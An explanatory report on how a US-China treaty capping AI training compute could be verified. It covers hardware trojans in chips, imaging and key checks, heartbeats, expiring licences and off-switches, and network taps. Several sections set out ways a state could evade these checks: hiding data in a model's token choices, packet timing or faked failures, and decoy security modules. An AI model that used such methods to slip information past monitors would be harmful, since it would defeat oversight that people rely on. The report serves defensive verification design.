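On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a slower AI chip that Nvidia had designed for China to comply with US export rules. A backdoor is a hidden way to get into a device or control it. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for tracking features in exported chips and said American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature, but it published no technical evidence.

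Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a blog post that a built-in kill switch would be a gift to hackers. He distinguished such a switch from optional software that the owner controls, such as the feature that wipes a lost phone.

Nvidia could deny the accusation but had no accepted way to disprove it. Even if the H20's circuits are clean, Nvidia could add new functions later because it signs the firmware. It has since built the location check described earlier, which some foreign customers must now use. A treaty's monitoring features would look much like that check to the state whose chips they monitor.

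A state that runs chips made by its rival worries about spying and remote shutdown, while a state that inspects chips its rival made and runs itself worries about false reports. False reports are probably harder to prevent, because the chips' owner wants the trojan that produces them to work. An American agency would need to get a signal into a guarded Chinese data centre to use a backdoor in an Nvidia H20, whereas the operators of a Huawei Ascend cluster could type the signal in themselves.

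### What a hostile maker could falsify

| What the maker falsifies | What it gains | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit | A hidden trigger that lets unapproved software run or reveals the keys | Design review and imaging |
| Keys | Copies that can sign false reports on any computer | Joint key generation |
| Start-up software | A chip that reports approved software while running something else | Imaging the start-up memory |
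| Stated speed | Operations that inspectors don't count | Comparison with known chips, then imaging |
| Security module | A decoy that answers inspectors while another circuit controls the chip | Tracing the module's connections |

If chip speeds were misreported, inspectors would miscount total operations. If Huawei understated the speed of its 2026 chips by 10 per cent, inspectors would miss computing power equal to that of 88,000 H100s. Timing the chip on a standard task might not reveal this, because a chip could recognise the test and slow down. For a more reliable figure, Baker and colleagues suggest using images of the circuits to work out how many operations they can do per clock cycle, then measuring the clock speed from the chip's electromagnetic emissions.

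The two states could agree on a well-studied, open-source security module and still be fooled by a decoy. Baker and colleagues warn that inspectors would have to confirm that the module controls the rest of the chip. A perfect copy of the module could sit in one corner of the chip and pass every test without controlling the AI work.

### Why the designer is harder to check than the factory

Most research on hardware trojans assumes an honest company that sends its design to a factory it doesn't fully trust. The company can compare the finished chip with its own files and treat any difference as suspicious. If the designer is also a suspect, this comparison isn't enough, because the design itself may contain a backdoor, and a chip built with that backdoor would match the files.

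Chip design has several stages, and a trojan can be inserted at any of them. Engineers first describe the circuit in a language that resembles a programming language. Software converts the description into a list of logic gates and their connections, and then into a layout, which is the exact pattern of every layer. Inspectors must therefore confirm that the description contains no backdoor, that the layout matches the description with nothing added, and that the chip matches the layout. Baker and colleagues consider this harder than checking a factory, though perhaps still possible.

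The maker first has to disclose its design files. Chip companies guard these closely, but Baker and colleagues point out that thieves have reportedly already taken many of the designs of leading AI chips, so disclosure may give away less than it seems. The states could also limit disclosure to the parts that matter for security. Aarne and Petrie would prefer small open-source designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, because makers of commercial chips are in a hurry and tend to compromise on security.

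Reviewers then look for backdoors, which even a published design may contain. Aarne and Petrie mention the long-standing suspicion that the US National Security Agency planted a weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG, an American standard for generating random numbers. The method was public, but whoever had chosen two of its constants might be able to predict its output, and nobody could tell from the constants alone whether this was so. Aarne and Petrie therefore want designers to justify every choice to reviewers from the other side. They expect that very suspicious states may accept only a new design that both sides develop together.

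Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a circuit meets its specification, can help with small designs. Baker and colleagues call it labour-intensive and hard to apply to complex hardware, though AI may make it cheaper. A proof also covers only the properties that somebody thought to specify.

### Taking chips apart

Once the design has passed review, inspectors choose finished chips at random and compare them with the layout. They grind or etch away one layer at a time, photograph each with an electron microscope, and use software to join thousands of images. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers.

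In the best-known public test of such comparisons, *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues examined four chips from successive manufacturing generations. Engineers name these generations in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for finer circuits. The researchers couldn't alter the finished chips, so one team secretly made ten changes to each chip's design files, adding or replacing cells, the small standard circuits from which designers assemble a chip. The other team had to find where the files differed from images of the chips.

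| Generation | Cells | Changes found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours |

The three missed changes were all replaced cells in the 28 nm chip, where a single hair or speck of dust could hide a whole row of cells. In Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, the researchers hoped that cleaner rooms and better microscopes would solve the problem.

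In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same images with a better comparison method they had developed, and caught all 40 of the original changes. But in the 28 nm generation, five pairs of cells with different functions had identical patterns of connectors, the feature that the method compares, so even cleaner images would not let it tell them apart. In most of these pairs, one cell gives the opposite output to the other, so swapping them inverts the result.

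Dorschel and colleagues demonstrated the danger by replacing two cells in the 28 nm layout of a small open-source processor. The altered processor treated every program as if it had full privileges, which would let an attacker bypass secure boot and read secret keys. The researchers did not manufacture this version.

Dorschel and colleagues left the nine cell types in those five pairs out of the design, so that any swap would involve cells that look different. This made the chip 0.013 per cent larger and barely affected its speed or power use. Two states could write this rule into a treaty, and reviewers could check the layout for the banned cells. However, Dorschel and colleagues expect more look-alike cells in chip generations with smaller features, and they assumed an honest designer, as Puschner and colleagues had.

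AI chips are also far larger than these test chips. The examined part of the 28 nm chip covered slightly less than one square millimetre. According to Epoch AI, the Ascend 950 has about 800 square millimetres of computing silicon, made with a 7 nm process. At the speed of the 2023 study, one microscope would need 3.4 years to photograph one layer of it, and the original software would raise about 300,000 false alarms. The finer circuits would probably take longer to photograph.

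*Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest over design files for 7 nm chips. Four teams, with 23 chip designers in total, tried to make layouts resistant to trojans, and three attackers tried to insert them. Even the best-defended layouts kept some exploitable weaknesses, which shows that trojans are hard to keep out. The contest didn't involve photographing finished chips, so it doesn't show how hard trojans are to find.

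### Trojans that leave the pattern unchanged

A maker can also add a trojan without changing the chip's wiring. Transistors get their electrical properties from dopants, small amounts of other elements that the factory adds to the silicon. Changing the dopants can leave a transistor permanently on or off while its shape stays the same.

In 2013, Georg Becker and colleagues showed how to plant a hardware trojan in a random-number generator based on Intel's. The generator's output still passed standard tests of randomness, but anyone who knew about the trojan could narrow the possible outputs from 2^128 to 2^32, or about four billion, which an ordinary computer can search quickly. If a chip used this generator to create its secret key, the chip's maker could find the key.

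*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes such trojans as nearly impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope. Dorschel and colleagues are less pessimistic, noting that some microscope techniques make dopants visible, but they expect good images of a whole chip to be expensive and difficult to obtain. It may still be possible to examine a small part of the chip.

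Baker and colleagues similarly propose photographing only the security module. If it covers one square millimetre, each layer would take about 37 hours at the speed of the 2023 study. Inspectors would also have to trace every connection between the module and the rest of the chip to rule out that it is a decoy, and confirm that the AI circuits can't run without it.

They also suggest that inspectors with 100 copies of a chip could expose a different layer in each and photograph all the layers at once. Inspectors could also use many electron beams on each layer, as the machines that make the factory's printing templates already do with up to 260,000 beams. Combining layers from different chips works if all the chips are the same. But a maker that used a second set of templates for a small share of its chips might escape detection, because inspectors might never see more than one layer of an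 altered chip.

Inspectors still have to reconstruct the circuit from the photographs. Specialists already do this in patent disputes, using software that identifies the gates and traces the wires between them. Inspectors also need to look for parts that a list of gates would omit. In 2016, researchers built a trojan around a tiny capacitor that gathered charge whenever a program repeated an unusual operation. Once enough charge had built up, the trojan switched on full privileges.

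Another option is to rerun the maker's design software and check whether it produces the same layout. But the software may give a different result each time, and running it for a single modern design can take 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores. Baker and colleagues list matching a scanned chip to its circuit description as an open research problem.

### Tests, keys and start-up memory

Testing a chip's behaviour is much cheaper than taking the chip apart. Inspectors can feed the chip random or malformed inputs and compare the results with a simulation of the design. They can also raise its clock speed until it fails. An extra circuit may slow some signals and make the chip fail at a lower speed than the design predicts.

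An attacker can get past such tests with a trojan that has a rare trigger. If the trigger is one particular 64-bit number, a tester that tries a billion numbers per second would need nearly 600 years to try them all. Dorschel and colleagues recommend routine electrical tests but think these provide only limited assurance against such trojans.

Even if the circuit is sound, the maker could have copied the chip's keys. Baker and colleagues list secure key generation among the challenges posed by an untrusted designer. One possible answer is to use a signature scheme in which two private keys can be added to make a new one, and anyone can compute the new public key from the two original public keys. The chip creates its own private key and reveals the matching public key. In a guarded room, an inspector then loads a second private key over a direct cable. The chip adds the two private keys,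 and both states calculate the combined public key and enter it in their registers.

The maker may know the chip's original key but not the inspector's, and the inspector doesn't know the chip's, so neither state can sign alone. A faulty random-number generator would not help the maker. However, the method fails if the chip secretly passes the inspector's key to its maker, so its security depends on how well the circuit is inspected.

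The last check is of the permanent start-up memory. The code stored there sends its own fingerprint, so malicious code could send the fingerprint of the legitimate version. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest exposing and scanning the memory, ideally just the part that holds the very first instructions. In many chips, each stored bit appears as a connection that is either present or missing. Some designs store bits as differences in dopants instead, and the two countries would do well to ban these designs.

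### Watching the factory

If inspectors watched the factory make the chips, there could be fewer problems for them to find in the finished ones. Aarne and Petrie propose this mainly for the guarantee processor. Each rival bloc would have a representative on site at all times. There would be cameras throughout the factory, and staff would be screened for links to intelligence services. The machines could be locked to the agreed design, so making anything else would require authorization from an international body.

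Someone other than the manufacturer would test every processor. Chips from each production line would go to randomly chosen test sites, so anyone cheating on a line could not count on a friendly laboratory. The longer tests on one finished device in 1,000, mentioned earlier, would include checking that the device disables itself when somebody tampers with it. Some of these devices would also be examined under a microscope. Outside security researchers could get random samples to attack.

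At that rate, inspectors would sample 1,500 devices from a year's production equal to Huawei's in 2026. At the speed of the 2023 study, one microscope would take about 5,100 years to photograph one layer of every Ascend 950 in the sample. Photographing only a one-square-millimetre security module on each chip would take 6.4 years, or about 11 weeks with 30 microscopes.

The factory work is also manageable. If a guarantee processor measures 20 square millimetres, a standard silicon wafer holds roughly 3,000, so 500 wafers would be enough for all 1.5 million chips. SemiAnalysis conservatively estimated SMIC's capacity for advanced chips in 2026 at 60,000 wafers a month. Observers would need to watch one small production line and could stay away from the most secret equipment. Processors made with an older manufacturing process, such as 40 nm, would be easier to photograph, but they would be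 slower and might not keep up with the AI chip's data.

Aarne and Petrie would also send each customer a random mixture of devices, so that nobody could plan to buy a whole compromised batch. This gives little protection if all the customers belong to the state that compromised the batch. Under a treaty, both countries would probably have to draw their devices from a common pool.

If the two states can't agree on one processor, each could supply its own. Aarne and Petrie describe a device that passes all data through both processors and locks if their outputs differ. A trojan that changed one processor's output would therefore lock the device unless the other processor had a matching trojan. This design might raise the cost of security from 5 to 10 per cent of the device's price, and both states would still have to trust the enclosure.

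Each bloc could build the protective enclosures for its rival's chips. Aarne and Petrie would not take this approach with a single guarantee processor, because a hidden flaw in its licensing function might let one country restrict the other's chips. China made a similar complaint about the H20 chip.

None of this covers chips already in use. Huawei will have made about 2.3 million Ascend chips in 2025 and 2026 without any foreign observers. If inspectors can't establish that these are sound, the main options Baker and colleagues see are to stop using them or to verify the chips' work by other means.

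### Should states give up on trusting each other's chips?

The system overview recommends that each state rely only on chips made at home rather than try to trust the other's. The two would share only simple parts without computing logic, such as glass fibres that split a beam of light. The overview argues that nobody can prove a complex chip has no hidden weakness, and notes that decades of attempts to build mutually trusted electronics for nuclear treaties produced only extremely simple devices. Even a network tap needs a sophisticated processor to convert light into data, and securing such a processor for one country's own use can take years.

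The evidence supports the draft on complete AI chips. Imaging missed changes on a 28 nm chip even under favorable conditions, with a design known to be genuine for comparison. An Ascend 950 would be harder to check because it has finer circuits and hundreds of times the area, and American inspectors would not trust its designer. Chinese inspectors would face the same problems with an Nvidia chip.

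A small security processor would be easier to trust. Two states could design it together, make it with an older process and photograph a useful number of samples. A trojan in the factory's templates would remain in every chip for years, so the other state could keep samples and examine them again with better microscopes. The risk of being caught later might deter a government that wants to stay in the treaty. But discovery could take years, and by then the cheating state might have trained the model it wanted.

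A joint processor is therefore worth developing for a later stage, but an agreement in the next few years would have to cover the Ascend and Nvidia chips that already exist. American inspectors would have to treat a signed report from an Ascend chip as a statement by the Chinese government, and check it against measurements from equipment they trust.

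## What should happen when chips stop reporting?

Inspectors need a rule for when a chip's signed report doesn't arrive. The chip may have broken, a cable may have come loose, or the chip may be on a truck to a hidden data centre. In a country with 100,000 AI chips, there will always be some that aren't reporting. The two states have to agree how many non-reporting chips they will tolerate, what evidence each one must leave, and whether a chip that goes on not reporting should stop working.

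### How a heartbeat works

A heartbeat is a signed message that a chip sends regularly to show that it is still present and running the agreed software. No treaty has set a format, but an exchange could go like this:

1. The inspecting state's server sends the chip a fresh random number, at a time the operator can't predict.
2. The chip adds its identity, the hash of its software, a counter that goes up by one with every reply, and the time since it last started up. It then signs the whole message.
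3. The reply has to arrive before a deadline, perhaps a few seconds later.
4. The server checks the signature, compares the counter and the time with those in the previous reply, and adds the result to a log. Both states keep a copy.

The counter and the running time reveal gaps. If reply 812 is followed by reply 815, the chip has signed two messages that the inspecting state never received. If a chip reports 500 hours of running time at noon and 20 minutes at one o'clock, it restarted at 12:40, and somebody may have loaded different software in between.

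Networks also lose messages. If the server checks 100,000 chips every hour, it should get 2.4 million replies a day. If one in 10,000 is lost, 240 replies will be missing on an ordinary day, so a chip should probably count as silent only after it misses several in a row.

A valid heartbeat proves that something is using the chip's key to answer, but not that the key is still in the same chip. The counter wouldn't reveal a copied key, because whoever holds the copy could continue the count. A heartbeat also doesn't show what the chip is computing, since a chip running forbidden training can answer as promptly as an idle one.

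Inspectors still have to visit and count the chips. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start checking chips against unique identifiers within a year.

### Sites without a connection

Some of the most sensitive data centres have no connection to outside networks, because their owners fear spies. Chips there can't report to a distant server, so inspectors have to collect the evidence when they visit. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons, already read their instruments on site while the facility's owner watches. Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same in data centres, and letting the owner examine a random sample of the instruments for hidden functions.

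Aarne and Petrie propose that each device keep a log of when it was switched on and off, and that its owner explain every period without power. This would make it harder to secretly switch a chip off to tamper with it.

Two of the methods for protecting job certificates would also work here: the counter that tracks time without approved software and the password held only in powered memory. But an ordinary power cut, like unplugging a chip, would erase the password, possibly from every chip in the building at once.

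Electricity meters can help inspectors tell these cases apart. Baker and colleagues suggest attaching them to the equipment that distributes power to each server, protected by tamper-evident packaging and cameras. If a server drew eight kilowatts all night while its logs showed all eight chips as off, the logs are false. If the meter read zero, the chips did no work in that server, but they could have been working elsewhere.

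The drawback of all these offline checks is delay. In the earlier example, 10,000 H100s took 90 days to do 3 × 10^25 FLOP. If inspectors come every three months, a state could finish a run of that size between two visits. With monthly visits, it could do about 10^25 FLOP before anyone read the logs.

### How many silent chips are normal?

Aarne and Petrie describe a "missing chips problem", in which a government moves some of its chips to a secret data centre and claims to have lost them. The claim is plausible only because some chips do go missing, so reducing genuine losses also makes cheating harder to hide.

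Breakdowns provide similar cover. The number of chips under repair follows from a simple formula:

silent chips at any time = number of chips × share that fail each day × days to repair

Suppose 0.1 per cent of 100,000 chips fail each day and repairs take three days. Then 100 chips fail every day and about 300 are not reporting at any time. If those 300 were secretly working at 40 per cent of 10^15 FLOP per second each, they could do about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP in a year.

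The 0.1 per cent is an assumption, but Meta's Llama 3 training run gives some idea of the real rate. If each of its 466 stoppages involved one broken chip, about 0.05 per cent of the chips failed each day. At that rate, if each broken chip were out of action for three days, about 160 of the 100,000 chips would be silent at any time, and they could do 2 × 10^24 FLOP in a year. If each stoppage instead took out a whole server of eight chips, about 1,300 would be silent, and they could do 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the EU's threshold. That figure is probably too high, because engineers can often restart a run without repairing anything. Still, a rule that lets operators remove one chip and keep the other seven reporting would greatly reduce the computing power that goes unreported.

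Inspectors could detect a sudden rise in false reports of breakdowns fairly easily. If 100 chips fail on an average day, about 3,000 fail in a month, and chance would usually change that total by only 50 or so. Twenty false reports a day would add 600. It would be harder to know the true failure rate, which may differ between chip models and between data centres. A state could exaggerate its failures from the first day of the treaty, so that the higher rate looked normal.

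The treaty should limit both how many chips can be missing at once and how long each chip can go without reporting. If it limited only the number, a state could keep the same 300 chips at a hidden site all year. If every chip had to report again within a week, the state would have to keep moving chips back and forth, and somebody might notice.

The next table adds two reasons besides repairs why chips stop reporting, again for a country with 100,000 chips. The 7 per cent figure comes from Dean and Larsen's example of an AI company, and the scrapping rate assumes that one failure in ten can't be repaired.

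| Claimed reason for silence | Chips | What they could do in a year if they all worked |
|---|---|---|
| Under repair | 300 | 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Spares, machines that are down and new racks (7 per cent) | 7,000 | 8.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Scrapped during one year | 3,650 | 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP |

The first two rows overlap, because the 7 per cent includes machines that are down. Spares are the largest gap at the start, but scrapped chips accumulate. After three years they would number nearly 11,000, more than in the 10,000-chip cluster of the earlier example, so a state that could falsely report chips as scrapped would have little need to smuggle any.

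### What a broken chip should leave behind

The best evidence that a chip has broken is the chip itself. Aarne and Petrie suggest sending failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction. The treaty could also require operators to hand in a broken chip before they get a replacement. Inspectors would check that the power meter on the chip's server shows a drop at about the time of the chip's last heartbeat.

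A broken chip can't sign messages with its cryptographic key, so inspectors can't use the key to identify it. A state could claim that a working chip had failed, hand over a different broken chip with a false label, and keep the working one. Each chip therefore needs an identifier that is hard to copy and still readable after the chip fails. For example, inspectors might photograph tiny marks on each chip's surface when they first register it, then check any chip returned as broken against the photographs.

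Scher and Thiergart also propose that both states monitor the portals through which equipment enters and leaves a data centre. They cite the START nuclear arms treaty as a precedent and think portal monitoring could be ready in under two years. Each state could keep spare chips in a sealed room without power inside the data centre. Inspectors would then need to check the seal and the number of chips, but the chips wouldn't need to send heartbeats.

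Even with these rules, a fire could destroy some chips beyond recognition, or thieves could take a shipment. Aarne and Petrie suggest that being able to deny missing chips an operating licence would help restore confidence after an honest loss. Where the chips went matters much less if they can't run without a licence.

### Licences that run out

An offline licence is a signed permission that expires, and a chip without a valid one slows down or stops. CNAS outlined a security module that would block a data-centre AI chip if its licence had expired. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes licensing as a "controllable pause button", because authorities could halt large AI projects even after the chips were in use. Under its proposal, each chip would have a budget in FLOP and need a new licence when the budget ran out. Some commercial hardware already has similar locks.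 According to O'Gara and colleagues, Intel sells licences that unlock extra functions on its chips.

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version that manufacturers might be able to add to existing chips with a firmware update. Each licence is a small file that names one chip, has its own number, and allows a set number of clock cycles. The chip checks that the licence names it, that the number is higher than on any licence it has already used, and that the regulator's signature is valid. It then stores the number, so that nobody can use the licence again, and starts counting down the cycles. At zero it halts until it gets another licence. The example licence allows 10^15 cycles, which would last about a week on a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles per second.

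Petrie roughly estimated that a robust version would take six months to develop, and thought the H100 probably had the necessary security features. But the chip may have little protected memory left to record used licences. If a chip has 100 spare fuses and blows one for each licence, weekly licences would use them up in less than two years. Owners could also save licences for a time when the regulator stopped issuing them. To prevent this, the regulator could demand signed proof that a chip had used its old licences before issuing new ones.

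This design works without a network connection because the operator can send in a list of chip identities and bring the licences back by hand. But it depends on the same firmware protections that a state laboratory would attack, and Petrie accepts that physical attacks could defeat it.

### Thousands of off-switches in one chip

Petrie's later design, the system of embedded off-switches, is meant to be much harder to attack. Each circuit generates a random number and sends it to the licence issuer. The issuer signs a licence for that number, and the circuit checks the signature and increases its allowance. Every operation uses up part of the allowance, and the circuit stops working when none is left. The design relies on withholding licences rather than sending a shutdown signal because an owner could block a signal by shielding the chip.

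The allowance also returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. That would help against smuggling, because the state would normally have to unplug a chip to move it, and the chip would then need a new licence at the hidden site. But the state could pass the hidden chip's random numbers to a registered data centre and request the licence from there, since the numbers don't show where they came from. The issuer should therefore license only as many chips as inspectors have counted, excluding any the state has reported broken.

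Sites without a connection are harder for this design than for the firmware version. Petrie estimates that each chip would have to send out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers, or a gigabyte for 100,000 chips. The inspected state would worry that a chip made by its rival was hiding secrets in those numbers, because well-encrypted data also looks random. One of Petrie's variants would ease this concern by combining each circuit's identity with a running count, so that the operator could predict every number and check that nothing else was leaving the building.

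Ansari sees a physical weakness in the design, because the circuits are spread across the chip with no single protective boundary around them. The circuits could also make the chip less reliable, and Petrie acknowledges that a flaw in them could block legitimate use.

Neither kind of licence affects chips that don't check for one. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors would first have to find chip factories and perhaps older clusters.

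### Could a rival switch off a country's computing?

If the inspecting state issues the licences, it can shut down its rival's AI chips by refusing to renew the licences. It would be most tempted to do so in a crisis, when the rival might need those chips for its military or its economy. After its complaint about the H20, China would be unlikely to accept chips that openly depended on American permission. Fear of a shutdown could also damage the treaty long before a crisis, because it would give a government good reason to stockpile unlocked chips, and its rival would see this as preparation for cheating.

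Aarne and Petrie describe an even worse case, in which one state secretly finds a way to free its own chips from control, then refuses to approve anything for the others. Its own computing continues while everyone else's stops.

Something outside the treaty might also shut the chips down. Anyone who destroyed every copy of the signing keys would permanently disable them, so Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups of the keys in several places. To guard against network failures that could stop licences from arriving, Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers carrying storage devices as a backup.

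Longer licences would give a threatened country more time, but they would also let a cheating country do more computing. With a one-day licence, 10,000 H100s could do about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP before they stopped, compared with 10^25 with a 30-day licence.

Requiring approval from several parties can make a hostile shutdown less likely, depending on the rule. If every party has to sign each licence, any one of them can stop the chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough, so a chip would stop only if all of them refused. But a treaty between two rivals can't use that rule, because each state would license its own chips.

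A majority rule avoids both problems but needs more countries. If five states can sign and a licence needs three signatures, the United States could shut down China's chips only if two other states also refused to sign, and China could license hidden chips only if two other states signed. Both would have to trust the other three to act independently. Rivals that can't agree on a neutral inspector may not be able to agree on three neutral signatories.

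Aarne and Petrie also propose a minimum level of computing that nobody could take away. Even without a current approval, a chip could work in a small cluster or run models that the authorities had already approved as safe. A country could then keep many of its everyday AI services during a dispute, though it couldn't train a large new model. They expect this minimum to be very challenging to build into early versions.

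Baker and colleagues suggest a way to remove the rival's veto. The inspected state would issue its own licences while the inspecting state only observed. A small, known group of the inspected state's chips would approve all requests, and the inspecting state would monitor all communication with these chips, either with a network tap or by controlling access to them. A hidden chip would need a licence too, so its request would appear in the records. The inspected state could keep backup approving chips in secure locations in case somebody sabotaged the first group.

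This arrangement can't stop a state from cheating openly, but it would warn the other side without giving it an off-switch. It would also reduce the number of critical keys. If the inspected state copied the signing key, it could license hidden chips without anyone noticing, but the two sides could prevent this by guarding only a few approving chips. They could also create the key jointly, so that neither ever held all of it.

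For a cap on training compute, licences that the other side only observes are probably better. The inspecting state mainly needs to learn about cheating early enough to respond, and rivals are unlikely to sign a treaty that lets either one shut down the other's chips. But the method works only if a state can't bypass the locks on chips it has hidden, and the AI chips now in use have no such locks. For those chips, inspectors would have to rely on heartbeats, physical counts, strict rules for broken hardware, and measurements that don't depend on what the chip reports.

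## Can devices outside the chip do the checking?

An AI chip needs code and data from outside, and its results are no use until they leave the building. Inspectors who don't trust the chip can therefore record everything that enters and leaves the data centre through its cables. If the declared jobs explain all of that traffic, a state has no obvious way to get the results of a secret job out.

The proposed device is a network tap, which copies or fingerprints the data passing along a cable. Taps are already common in finance, and the German stock exchange has used about 60 to record trading traffic. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, the 2026 working draft, is the fullest plan for using them in a treaty. It relies on existing chips and mostly ordinary components, so it doesn't have to wait for new AI hardware. Naci Cankaya of MIRI wrote it and is also the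 first author of *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, which gives a detailed design for the tap, so the two papers are not independent evidence that the idea would work.

### One request, start to finish

Suppose a user sends a question to a chatbot that runs on a few hundred AI chips, whose only outside connection is a cable with a tap on it. The cable also carries other users' questions, staff logins and file downloads, and the tap does not distinguish between them. It collects packets, the small chunks in which networks carry data, into fixed groups and computes a hash of each group. It does the same with the chatbot's answer, which leaves the servers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

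Both states receive the hashes, record when they arrive and store them. The tap doesn't add timestamps, because its maker could hide messages in their last few digits. The inspected state keeps the data and a list of which hashes cover which jobs. In an example from the fingerprinting paper, each hash covers 150 packets and each packet carries one token. The first hash covers a 120-token answer and the first 30 tokens of the next one, so the inspected state has to produce both answers if anyone asks about that hash.

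Later, the inspecting state picks hashes at random and sends its choice into a sealed room inside the data centre. The room holds a trusted cluster that includes a computer from each state. The draft recommends adding at least one more from a third party. The inspected state supplies the data behind the chosen hashes, along with the model and settings it used. Each computer then rebuilds the question and answer from the packets, checks that they match the hashes, and runs the model again to see if it gives the same answer. It also checks whether the job followed the rules, for example by using a model on an approved list.

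The computers compare their verdicts, and nothing leaves the room unless they agree. If the job was fine, the inspecting state gets back only the hashes it asked about. If it wasn't, the verdict can identify the hashes of the suspicious data without revealing the data.

If the inspected state can't produce data that matches a hash, it fails the check. A different answer on the second run could also come from a technical fault, so the states would have to investigate it, as they would any disagreement between the computers.

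### How each side checks the other's electronics

The tap belongs to the inspecting state but sits in the inspected state's building and reads private traffic. The inspected state needs to be sure that the tap sends out only hashes. The draft proposes putting a splitter on the tap's outgoing fibre. The simplest splitter is a set of glass strands fused together so that light from one passes into the others. It contains no electronics, and either side can examine it under a microscope. The inspected state gets a copy of everything the inspecting state receives, computes the same hashes from its own data and compares the two.

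A rigged tap could send the right hashes while also sending hidden information through tiny changes in their timing or in the light itself. The inspected state therefore passes the signal through its own device, which converts the light to electricity and back and sends it on at times the tap can't control. Because this device could alter the hashes, another splitter returns a copy of the final signal to the inspecting state's tap, which compares it with what it sent.

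The link that carries the inspecting state's choices into the sealed room must be one-way. The sending end has a laser but no light detector, the receiving end has a detector but no laser, and a component between them blocks light travelling backwards. The inspected state also puts splitters on the link to watch for any return signal.

Rerunning a large model takes powerful AI chips, which are much harder to secure than a tap. In the draft's solution, a small, simple computer gives the AI chip the inputs but withholds the answer that the inspected state declared. Even a compromised chip then has to do the calculation, because it has no declared answer to repeat. The small computer compares the chip's result with the declared answer.

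Each state relies on its own simple devices and on pieces of glass that both can inspect. The inspecting state can still abuse the arrangement by deliberately making its computer give a wrong verdict. The release then fails, and that failure can carry one bit of information to the outside. The states would need to agree on how many such failures to tolerate. The comparison also gives little protection if all the computers have the same flaw, so the computers need to come from different suppliers and run different software.

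### Hiding results in ordinary traffic

The inspected state could also cheat, by hiding the results of a secret job in traffic that looks innocent. Each packet's header has fields, such as port numbers, that the sender can choose freely, and a state could use them to encode a message. In the fingerprinting paper, a gateway device overwrites these fields with random values. The two states generate the values jointly, as they would when choosing chips to inspect, so neither state controls them. The gateway also holds packets for a few milliseconds and releases them on a fixed schedule.

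That still leaves some room to hide data. The paper's estimates for the answers and the faked failures assume a data centre with 200,000 chips, all serving users.

| Hiding place | Estimated capacity | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of words in the models' answers | 40 million bits per second | Make answers exactly repeatable |
| Number of packets sent every 10 milliseconds | About 1,900 bits per second on a 100-gigabit link | Fix the number for each connection |
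| Order of packets from different connections | Potentially very high | Fix the order |
| Faked breakdowns that cut answers short | About 1,000 bits per day | Look for unusual failure rates |

The model's text output is the biggest problem. A model chooses each token partly at random from several likely ones, so a state could steer those choices to encode a hidden message. Running the model again with the same random numbers removes most of this freedom but leaves about 0.1 bits per token. At 400 million tokens per second, that is enough to leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes that the state controls all the answers.

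Taps at the edge of the building catch large results on their way out, but they don't stop the work that produces them. A thousand bits a day is too little to steal a model, but it could carry the scores of a few dozen experiments. The gateway doesn't limit what a state hides in incoming data, so a state could disguise the code for secret experiments as users' questions, run them, and find out which one worked. The paper acknowledges this kind of gap and says that inspectors would also have to account for how the chips spent their time.

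So far, the researchers have tested the gateway's logic only in a software simulation, which handled 39 megabits per second. A typical link at the edge of a data centre is about 2,500 times faster. Another group has built a device that cleans headers at that speed, but they assume that a single trusted party controls it. The paper estimates that a small team could build a demonstration in a few months.

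### Why the same job can give two answers

Re-running a job is convincing only if an honest job gives the same result twice, and it may not, because computers round their results. For example, suppose a computer that keeps four digits has to add 1,000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 1,000, it rounds down after each addition and the total is 1,000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds up to 1,001. AI chips add up huge numbers of values, in an order that depends on how the software divides the work. Most of the resulting differences are tiny, but one may occasionally change which token the model picks, and with it the rest of the answer, so that an honest job no longer matches the hash.

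Under the draft, the inspected state would record whatever determines the order of the additions, including the type of chip, the software versions, how the chips shared the model, and the batch size, meaning how many requests they processed together. Only the batch size changes while the model is running, so the extra record is small. Cankaya has used this approach to exactly reproduce the arithmetic of Qwen3 4B, a small open model. The Chinese company DeepSeek has also released software that runs its own large model with identical results whatever the batch size.

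*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a more forgiving test, which measures how well a permitted computation predicts each token that left the building. The better the prediction, the less hidden information the tokens could have carried, so an honest operator doesn't need a perfect match.

One commenter on the draft doubted that exact repetition was practical, because a single unpredictable component in the software would break it, and any update could too. Cankaya replied that the common programs for running models already give identical results when conditions stay the same. The commenter accepted this for running models but not for training them.

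Commenters also worried about the last step, in which software judges whether a job obeyed the rules. If the treaty bans certain uses, an AI reviewer may have to decide what a job was for. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, a million checks a day would produce 1,000 false alarms, and a real violation could go unnoticed among them. A treaty that limits only training compute largely avoids this problem, since inspectors wouldn't have to judge anyone's intentions.

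### Re-running part of a training job

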